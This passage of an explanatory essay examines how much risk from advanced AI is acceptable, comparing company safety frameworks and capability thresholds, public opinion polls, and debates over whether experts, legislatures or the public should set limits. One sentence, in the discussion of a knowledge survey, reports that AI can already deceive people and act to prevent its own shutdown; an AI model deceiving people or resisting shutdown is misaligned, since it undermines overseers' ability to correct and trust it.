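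Their proposal would be useful even if the estimates were poor, because nobody can tell whether a capability threshold of 60% is too strict or too lax without a stated level of risk. Stating the level also lets critics challenge the number of groups or the experts' judgement. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the level. Experts have also said in a survey who should set it (see "Who should decide when regulators and the public disagree?").

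Capability thresholds work best while models are below them, because once a model crosses one, the risk depends on safeguards whose reliability is much harder to measure than the model's capabilities.

### What the three leading companies promise

Anterola and colleagues compare the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in mid-2026. Their thresholds for stronger safeguards were, in shortened form:

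| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; a higher level covers help for expert teams with weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: help for experts with new ones, or doing all the work itself | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
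| Cyberattacks | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

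Google DeepMind's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks depend on harm, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, so the same model might cross one and not the other. The wording is also hard to apply. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that, on a literal reading of its higher threshold, "many models already" gave significant help with new biological weapons. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold because a literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind, and said it would probably change the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a threshold that the company does not apply as written.

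A company can be cautious without a threshold. In April 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had reached the company's High level for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack but triggered nothing in Anthropic's framework, which had no threshold for hacking. Anthropic still gave the model only to selected organisations, a sensible choice that its framework did not require.

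### The few numbers in company frameworks

Some companies specify how much harm counts as catastrophic. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI, the developer of Grok, sets the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would therefore count as catastrophic for xAI and under the two state laws, but would not meet OpenAI's definition. None of the 12 companies in the assessment combined such a figure with a maximum probability.

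In August 2025 xAI's risk management framework also set two numerical limits on behaviour. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of requests that it should refuse. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs.

These are real acceptability thresholds that outsiders could check, but they are lax. If each attempt had a one in 20 chance of success, independently of the others, someone who tried 20 phrasings of a forbidden request would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would pass. Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving such limits from an acceptable level of harm. The framework did not do this for either limit, so it is hard to see why the figures should be one in 20 and one in two.

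### Clauses about rivals

Several frameworks let a company take more risk if its competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a disaster possible. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own and published its reasons.

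A reasonable argument for such clauses is that withholding a model deprives legitimate users of its benefits and protects almost nobody if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. But the clauses can also lower standards step by step. If companies' rules allow each release to be 10% riskier than the most dangerous model already available, ten successive releases could multiply the risk by 2.6 without any company breaking its rules. A minimum standard for all companies would prevent this.

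Companies can also make their frameworks vaguer without citing rivals. Google DeepMind's earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of "substantially accelerating", and the newer version removed the example. The company can now say that a wider range of results falls below its threshold.

### A common limit for hacking

Anterola and colleagues tried to develop minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For cyberattacks, they start from the expected harm of each type of attack in a year:

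expected harm = number of attacks × probability of success × harm per successful attack

One type is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. The paper assumes that without AI there are 50,000 attempts on large companies a year, that half succeed and that each success costs $4 million, which makes $100 billion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview would add 5,000 attempts with a 60% chance of success, and therefore $12 billion of harm. (If it also raised existing criminals' success rate from 50% to 60%, the increase would be $32 billion.)

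Adding up ten types of attack gives these totals for different ways of releasing the model:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.3 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

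With a limit on harm of $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut the harm to about 1.5% of what an open service would cause. The calculation usefully assesses a model together with how it is released, since a model that is acceptable when only vetted customers can use it can be unacceptable as a download.

The totals are a weak basis for a rule. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs to illustrate the method, and scaled them to an estimate that the world loses $500 billion a year to cybercrime. The true figure could be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% success rate comes from a simulation in which Mythos Preview completed six attacks out of ten, but multiplying separate estimates for each stage of an attack gives only 8.4%. The totals also leave out the model's help to defenders, which could prevent many of the attacks.

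The $1 billion limit also fails to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion in harm for a model that never completes the simulated attack, so the limit would keep much weaker models off the market too. Most of that harm comes from large numbers of common crimes such as phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords). The $1 billion in California's law refers to a single incident, so applying it to a whole year of small crimes makes it far stricter.

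The paper proposes a threshold that does not rely on the dollar figures: a developer should add safeguards once a model completes the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, using a fixed amount of computing power and an agreed number of trials. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten trials and Mythos Preview in six, while no earlier model in the comparison had succeeded. This test is clearly better than phrases such as "severe scale" because different companies could run it and outsiders could check it. The number of trials needs to be chosen carefully, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten.

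### Why biology gets no number

The same formula applies to biological attacks, but nobody has data to put into it. Sophisticated attempts are so rare that their yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete modern attack succeeds, and the number of deaths would be hypothetical. Researchers can correct a bad estimate of ransomware losses using new figures, but they have no such figures for engineered epidemics.

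Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages: planning it, obtaining the material, enhancing it, preparing it for use, releasing it and avoiding detection. The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage. If AI raised the chance of good planning from 20% to 100%, the attack would be five times as likely to succeed, but a one-in-a-million chance would rise only to one in 200,000. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, but the main obstacles are practical tasks such as obtaining and preparing the material.

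Even the tests that come closest to a full attack are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory plans as people without it. The ratio rose to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just short of Anthropic's warning level of two, and the company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences could be due to chance. The practical obstacles may also shrink as AI gets better at designing organisms and running laboratory equipment.

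The paper therefore describes what a threshold would need but does not set one. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each practical stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates, but no such set of estimates exists yet. The threshold might be a doubling of the overall chance of success.

In the meantime, companies have to decide what to release. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, although neither company was sure that its model had. This is a sensible way to act without a number, because an unnecessary precaution causes some inconvenience, while leaving out a necessary one could kill many people.

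### How fast is too fast?

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues found that a limit of five times the earlier rate of progress for at least three months roughly fits all three companies' wording. Three months at that rate bring a year of extra progress, as does a year at double the earlier rate, which is Anthropic's threshold.

The paper tested the rule on Mythos Preview with an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's best score had risen by 16 points in 134 days, or about 44 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 16 points a year. That is 2.7 times as fast, well below the rule's limit of five. It exceeds the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, but the faster pace had lasted only about four months. The rule can confirm an acceleration only after it has happened, so it would make a poor early warning. The paper recommends it as a minimum that companies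 could make stricter.

### Who chose the limits?

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score poorly.

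Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Meta did best with 22%, ahead of OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Better tests might help companies measure risk, but companies could state how much risk they are willing to take without waiting for them, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for reactors in 1986.

The companies scored even lower on seeking outside guidance or public input on the level of risk. Almost all of them got zero. Google DeepMind got 10%, for drawing on research and on information shared within the industry.

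## How much risk from AI does the public say it will accept?

Several pollsters have asked the public how much risk from AI is acceptable, but few AI companies have. Most respondents want AI to be very safe, and many would wait years for safe AI. Their answers are much harder to turn into a threshold, because most of the questions don't mention a probability and small changes in wording can change the results a lot.

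### As safe as flying

The most useful questions come from a 2025 University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, because some questions offered a trade between a stated risk and a stated benefit. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Of the respondents, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

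Noetel, a psychologist at the university, uses the results to argue that Australia should require safety tests and independent audits. In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64% of respondents said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up 12 points since 2024.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people would lose by waiting. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. Cutting its probability from 5% to 0.5% would save 36 million lives on average. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year from disease, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile because it would lead to only 10 million deaths, but a 50-year delay would lead to 50 million and would not be. Noetel's summary of the question doesn't mention any such deaths, and support might be lower if the question did.

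The refusals of a 1% risk are harder to explain by self-interest. In Bostrom's calculation, someone with 40 years left to live should accept a 33% risk of death for another 20 years. People who refuse 1% may be thinking of their children, or of everyone else who would have to take the gamble with them. They may also doubt that AI would deliver the benefits. Whatever the reason, the result supports Häggström's objection to inferring what people want from what would lengthen their lives. (With 933 participants, the margin of error is about three points, so "half" could be a small majority or a large minority.)

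### Where the 4,000 comes from

Noetel writes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than commercial aviation according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times riskier according to AI experts. He compares the lower figure to five large airliners crashing every day. Flying kills about 150 people a year, so 4,000 times the risk would mean 600,000 deaths a year.

His article doesn't show the calculation, but forecasts from an earlier tournament on risks to humanity lead to almost the same figures. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* lists them. Superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, gave a 2.1% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction. AI experts gave 12% and 3%. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters'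 figures give:

1. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, so a 0.38% chance of it means an average of 30.4 million deaths.
2. The other 1.72% covers catastrophes that people survive. If each kills 800 million, that adds 13.8 million deaths.
3. The total is 44.2 million deaths over 75 years, or about 590,000 a year.
4. Dividing by aviation's 150 deaths a year gives a ratio of about 3,900.

The same steps with the AI experts' figures give a ratio of about 28,000.

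### Can a flight be compared with a forecast?

A risk per flight and a forecast to 2100 can be compared after converting them to the same unit, but the choice of unit makes an enormous difference. This table uses the superforecasters' figures:

| Unit | Flying | AI | AI compared with flying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the world per year | 150 | 590,000 | 3,900 times as risky |
| Yearly risk to someone who takes ten flights | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 14,000 | 220 times as risky |
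| Risk per flight, or per request for someone who makes 20 chatbot requests a day | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 99 million | A third as risky |

The last row is misleading because people can avoid the risk of a flight by staying at home, but they can't avoid an AI catastrophe by not making a request to an AI. It is fairer to compare the yearly risk to one person. By that measure, AI is still hundreds of times as dangerous as flying is for a fairly frequent traveller.

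The image of five crashes a day is also misleading because aviation's 150 deaths are an average of actual accidents, while the superforecasters thought there was a 97.9% chance of no AI catastrophe. Spreading the risk evenly over 75 years also assigns today's chatbots the same risk as much more capable future systems, so Noetel is wrong to describe the result as the risk Australians "currently face". On the other hand, an average of deaths per year gives no extra weight to extinction, from which nobody could recover. The ratio of 4,000 is much too precise, but the forecasts would have to be hundreds or thousands of times too high for AI to be as safe as flying.

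For AI to match aviation's deaths per year, the chance of extinction by 2100 would have to fall from 0.38% to about one in a million, with the chance of smaller catastrophes falling in proportion. Probably few of the 94% who wanted aviation-level safety had such a figure in mind. If the half of participants who did not refuse the 1% risk would accept it, at least 44% of the sample both wanted aviation-level safety and would accept a risk about 700 times as deadly. They could defend both answers, since solving climate change justifies more risk than a slightly better chatbot does. But then aviation-level safety cannot be the threshold for every use of AI.

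### "Proven safe"

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, had the polling firm Bryson Gillette survey 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. The resulting report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), emphasises that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed (30%) or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. For AI as capable as human experts, 17% chose never and 40% wanted proof of safety first. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

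Participants also chose who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, closely followed by national regulators. Independent scientific organisations came third and the companies developing AI came fourth.

The poll is good evidence that people dislike the present approach, but "proven safe" doesn't specify how likely good behaviour must be. One participant might take it to mean a 99% chance and another complete certainty. Nobody can guarantee how an AI system will behave, so participants who demand certainty are in effect choosing "never".

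People also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software were both among the three most popular approaches, although most software, unlike medicines, needs no approval before release. Among people who work in AI, slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

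Polls by organisations without a stake in the result help to show how much a sponsor affects the findings. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But when Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47% wanted them to slow down. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The option of slowing down probably explains much of the gap, because many people prefer it when a pollster offers it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

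### What changes when the question changes

The AI Policy Institute, a US think tank that favours safety rules for advanced AI, tested different wordings on 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results for three choices about the most advanced systems:

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
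| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban is either 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. In a similar test, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from no AI rules to safety rules plus job protections such as retraining. The safety rules may therefore explain only part of the fall.

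Voters can still have real views despite these changes. The break-even likelihood also depends on the alternative, and someone can reasonably prefer good rules to a ban and a ban to no rules. But a politician who quoted only the 63% would give a very misleading picture of what voters want.

Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it. Support was higher still when voters only had to agree or disagree with a statement. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they can demonstrate control, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Neither statement mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical research, and without one there seems little reason to oppose an off switch.

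Offering a middle option can also have a large effect on survey answers. Safe AI Campaign's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) found that Australians' favourite approach was "balanced" regulation. When people could choose only between minimal and strict rules, 69% chose strict.

The AI Policy Institute recruited its voters from panels that anyone can join. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves out such polls because they can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Roser compares five surveys with random samples, all of which had more negative answers about AI than positive ones. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer in its March 2026 poll and found 55% expecting more harm than good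 and 34% the reverse. Pew offered a middle answer and found 52% more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned. The AI Policy Institute's figures of 56% concerned and 18% excited are close to Pew's, so its sample was probably not very unusual.

### Do the experts know better?

People may want stricter limits than experts do because they expect more harm, because they mind the same harm more, or because they don't trust the companies involved. Better evidence can correct mistakes about how likely a harm is, but not settle disagreements about how much it matters. Distrust of the companies is a reason to have tests they don't control.

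The public sometimes expects less harm from AI than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel for the probability that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, the experts' median estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If the public's estimates are also low for these larger disasters, its demands for safety cannot come simply from overestimating the danger.

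A German study found a gap in the other direction. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, had 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public each rate 15 scenarios from a list of 71, such as AI driving cars or running companies. Converted to a scale from −100 to +100, the average ratings were:

| | Experts | Public |
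|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Risk to oneself | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

For each group, Brauner and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts overall value from risk and benefit. Benefit influenced the experts' judgements 3.19 times as much as risk did, compared with 1.95 times for the public. The researchers take this as a sign that experts discount risk more heavily than the public does.

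However, the public is more negative than the experts mainly because the two groups differ in how risky and beneficial they think AI will be, not because they weight risk and benefit differently. Putting the public's ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives an overall value of −20, the same as the public's own. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's equation gives about 0, slightly more positive than the experts' own value. The experts' equation puts less weight on risk, but its lower baseline offsets this.

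That is still only partly a disagreement about facts, because a "high risk" rating can combine how likely a harm is with how much someone would mind it. Members of the public gave AI that "destroys humanity" a risk score of 42 and AI that "knows everything about me" a score of 61. They may have considered the second much more likely. A regulator could not set a safety limit from such scores.

Some scenarios do reveal a difference in values. Experts and the public both thought it fairly likely that AI would destroy many jobs (scores of 57 and 46) and rated the risk almost the same. Yet experts were close to neutral about it overall (+3), while the public was negative (−34). Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so the exact figures are uncertain. Academics who study AI may see new possibilities where other people see lost wages, and their technical knowledge gives them no special authority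 on how to weigh the two.

People's beliefs about AI can also be linked to what they want from it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. Those who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build AGI. The experts' views on whether to build AGI could have shaped their beliefs about turning it off, or the other way round.

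People who know more about AI aren't necessarily less afraid of it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79% of people who scored high on a test of what AI can do considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored low. But people earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so the test partly measured awareness of the dangers.

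### When people don't believe the figures

Trust affects the answers even when people agree about everything else. Someone who doubts a company's tests should estimate a higher risk than the company does, so they could agree with its limit and still oppose the release. A convincing outside test might change their mind, but lowering the limit would not.

Few people trust the companies. Only 23% of the Australians in the University of Queensland's survey trusted technology companies to make AI safe, and Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year. Noetel reports that nine in ten Australians said safeguards such as independent audits and mandatory safety tests would increase their trust. This suggests that some of the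 opposition is to who controls the evidence rather than to the level of risk, although people who predict more trust in a survey may not go on to feel it.

### The trouble with 1%

Small probabilities are hard for anyone to judge. The organisers of the forecasting tournament behind Noetel's figures also asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction. The median answer was 5% with one wording and one in 15 million with another. A regulator could not use either number, because the answers depended more on the wording of the question than on anything the participants knew about extinction.

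Questions about concern avoid this problem by leaving out the probability, but that makes the answers of little use for setting a threshold. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), only 25% of Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years. The surveys differ in country, date and wording, and someone who thinks the chance is one in 1,000 could reasonably answer yes or no to either question.

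"Catastrophe" is similarly vague unless the pollster defines it. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, who counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030 if nothing changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts considered only events that kill a tenth of humanity, and gave such an event a 1% chance by 2030 even with rapid progress. A person might accept a 5% chance of the first kind of catastrophe but refuse a 0.5% chance of the second.

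The Australian questions are better because they attach numbers to a choice, but the choice is hypothetical. To test whether people respond to the numbers, researchers could offer a second group a ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 0.05% to 0.005%, which would prevent only a hundredth as much harm on average. If support stayed near 80%, the answers would reflect a general wish for caution, and a regulator could learn very little from the original figures of 5% and 0.5%.

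### A billion users

More than a billion people use AI. Under Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from behaviour, this might suggest that they have accepted its risks, even if they tell pollsters otherwise. Many people use AI and also express concern about it in polls. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 46% used AI tools at least weekly and 64% wanted superhuman AI delayed until proven safe or never developed, so at least 10% were in both groups. Gallup found that 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, even as young adults adopted the technology.

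People can consistently use a chatbot and want strict limits on AI, because one person's use has almost no effect on the risk to society. Suppose AI development has a 1% chance of killing everyone over the next decade, and a billion users are equally responsible for that risk. If one of them stopped, the risk would fall by one in 100 billion. Someone who values their life at $10 million (40 years at Jones's $250,000 a year) should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove the whole risk, but only a hundredth of a cent to remove their own share. If the chatbot is worth more to them than that, they have a good reason to keep using it and an equally good reason to vote for strict limits.

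People who give up chatbots are as exposed to an AI catastrophe as people who use them. The most serious risks also come mainly from models that companies have yet to build, so someone who uses today's chatbot to plan a holiday is not expressing a view on whether a company should build superintelligence. Some people have little choice about using even today's tools, for example because their employer requires it.

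Usage is better evidence about risks that fall on the user. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot for recipes after a few have turned out badly probably finds its error rate acceptable for cooking. The inference is weaker for medical advice, where a user may never discover that an answer was wrong, and it doesn't apply to people harmed by somebody else's use.

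## Who should decide when regulators and the public disagree?

A regulator may want to allow an AI system that most people would forbid, such as a powerful model with a small chance of causing a disaster. A regulator may also want to forbid a system that many people like, such as a companion chatbot that harms a few of its users. People have argued about who should settle such disputes since long before modern AI, mostly over chemicals, nuclear waste and other industrial hazards. Some have favoured experts, and others the public, legislatures, the people exposed to the risk, or the market.

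### The case for experts

Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public pressure makes governments spend money on the wrong dangers. Zubler's (1994) review of the book repeats some of his examples. The clean-up of a waste dump in New Hampshire cost an extra $9.3 million so that children could safely eat its dirt on 245 days a year instead of 70, although the site was a swamp where no children ate dirt. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion for each life saved. A rule on sewage disposal would have saved one life every five years but caused ten deaths from cancer over the same period, because it encouraged cities to burn the waste.

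Breyer blamed poor risk regulation on a cycle in which people overestimate well-publicised risks, Congress responds with strict and inconsistent laws, and the shaky science behind those laws makes people trust the government even less. He wanted a small group of senior civil servants, with experience in several agencies and protection from political pressure, to compare risks across the whole government. Without such a comparison, an AI regulator could easily spend most of its budget on a chatbot failure that made the news while a hospital tool kept missing tumours.

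Joe Biden, then a senator, called Breyer "presumptuous and elitist" for this proposal. Breyer answered that Congress and the public can control a few clear policy choices more easily than a mass of separate decisions. A better objection is that the agencies in his examples already employed experts, and Breyer himself complained that regulators get "tunnel vision" and pursue one danger so zealously that they forget the cost. *Behavioral Public Choice*, a critique of government policy, adds that regulators tend to overestimate small risks in their calculations, much as ordinary people do. Breyer's group could correct some of these mistakes by comparing agencies with one another. But its members would still need to decide how much a life is worth, which they couldn't work out from expertise in toxicology or machine learning.

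### The case for the public

Even measuring a risk involves a choice of values that testing cannot settle. Suppose an AI system for sending out ambulances saves 100 people who would each live another five years, but causes the deaths of 20 people who would each have lived another 50. An expert who counts deaths would approve the system because it saves 80 more people than it kills, but one who counts years of life would reject it because it gains 500 years and loses 1,000.

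In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), the psychologist Paul Slovic calls defining risk "an exercise in power", since whoever picks the definition influences which policy looks best. He argues that the public is not irrational, and that scientists' worldviews affect their judgements too, especially at the limits of their expertise. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has likewise defended people who reject risks that experts accept, for example because nobody asked for their consent.

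People's demands depend on what they believe about the facts as well as on their values. Suppose most voters want to ban a cancer-detection tool because they think it misses 20% of tumours, when it misses 5% and doctors miss 10%. If the voters would accept any tool that does better than a doctor, a ban would go against their values. But if they want a person to make the diagnosis even when the tool is more accurate, correcting the figure would not change their minds.

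### Values and blunders

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a case for experts in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that people judge risks with mental shortcuts that often mislead them, and that agencies protected from politics should use cost-benefit analysis instead. He thought governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders".

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that factual beliefs about risk are hard to separate from values, because people tend to form beliefs that fit their view of a good society. They call this tendency cultural cognition. For example, people who distrust big business more readily believe that factories are dangerous than people who admire it. Experts who dismiss such beliefs as mistakes may therefore be overriding values as well. Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is mostly another source of error, and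 that officials are hardly being undemocratic when they ignore errors of fact.

The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) describes a decade of research that found the most reflective people were the most polarised on divisive subjects such as climate change and gun control. Sunstein's view implies the opposite, that people who think more carefully should agree more with experts and with each other. In one experiment, participants had to work out from a table of numbers whether a skin cream worked, and those who were better at maths did better. When a similar table showed whether gun control had reduced crime, mathematical skill helped much more if the right answer suited the participant's politics.

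This is strong evidence that education alone won't end every dispute about risk, but the wrong answers are still wrong. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic insisted that a democracy cannot simply dismiss popular views of risk, but conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want respect for every such view, however mistaken.

On subjects that don't divide people politically, such as artificial sweeteners, people who know more science agree more with the experts. Better information is therefore more likely to settle disputes about AI as long as opinions about it don't follow party lines.

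Sunstein and his critics could both accept a rule that governments should follow the preferences people would have if they had the facts right. Those preferences are hard to find out. Cost-benefit analysts infer them from choices such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, but a miner's wage may be a poor guide to what the miner thinks of a hiring algorithm. Another way is to give a group of people the evidence, let them question experts and then ask what they want, which takes longer but relies less on guesswork.

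Kahan and colleagues suggest that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be quite different from his own, namely that cost-benefit analysis can keep the law out of fights over whose vision of society should win. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan describes this function as "stealthy". The stealth is also a weakness, because people who discover that officials have hidden a moral choice in a cost-benefit calculation have good reason to trust them less.

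### Letting legislatures choose the limit

A natural compromise is for elected legislators to set a limit on acceptable risk and for an agency to decide whether a system meets it. For example, a parliament could set the highest acceptable annual chance of an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people, and the agency could choose the tests. The agency could then replace a hacking test that had become too easy without another vote in parliament.

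Legislators often avoid choosing an acceptable level of risk. The EU's AI Act requires risks to be acceptable without stating a level, and a politician who votes for a number may have to defend it to the families of people who die even when the limit is met. Breyer also thought that legislatures overreact to public fears. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, an article on catastrophic risks, argues that politicians respond to such fears by creating regulators that are prone to inconsistency. It concludes that most proposed reforms conflict with politicians' wish to respond to voters, and that the only plausible remedy is to give agencies more resources.

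An agency with enough staff could make the choice easier by giving legislators two or three possible limits, with an estimate of the deaths and costs under each. They would still have to choose, but they couldn't deny the costs of a stricter limit or the harm from a looser one.

### Consent and compensation

People exposed to a risk have a stronger claim to decide on it than other voters, especially when somebody else gets the benefit. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a US National Research Council report, mentions Nevadans' objections to a proposed nuclear waste repository. Many thought it unfair to choose a state with no nuclear power plants, and studies of leaks could not resolve that complaint.

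Giving each person a veto would stop almost everything. If each person has a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that everyone agrees is 37% in a group of 100 but only 0.004% in a group of 1,000. A veto makes more sense for a community. A town could vote on whether to allow robotaxis, for instance, although a vote against them might deny safer cars to the residents who voted in favour.

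Compensation lets a project go ahead while giving something to the people it endangers. Suppose an AI system saves an electricity company £10 million a year but puts 1,000 residents at risk. The company could offer each of them £2,000 a year and keep £8 million. If each resident wanted at least £20,000 a year, compensation would total £20 million, which is more than the savings, and the company should not use the system.

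If companies could pay people to accept risks from AI systems, they would have a reason to put their most dangerous systems in poor areas, where people will usually accept less money. A legal minimum safety standard would limit this problem, since companies could not pay people to accept a greater risk than it allows. Some people also refuse on principle to put a price on safety.

Nobody could collect compensation after human extinction, so a developer would have to pay in advance. At the earlier figure of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk, paying 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Most people are poorer than the Americans that figure is based on and might accept less, but no developer could afford even a tenth of the total.

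### Developers and markets

Zubler agreed with much of Breyer's economics but thought he gave officials too much power. He argued that regulation should copy the bargain well-informed people would strike for themselves, and that governments should first try giving people the information. Breyer thought someone reading a medicine label wants to know what to do, not the probability of harm. Zubler replied that people take medicines for different purposes and have different attitudes to risk, so there may be no single right answer.

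This is a good argument for letting adults use a chatbot that sometimes gives bad recipes, as long as they know how often it does. But the victims of a biological attack would not be party to the sale, so the argument is a poor one for letting the market decide how likely a model may be to help with such an attack.

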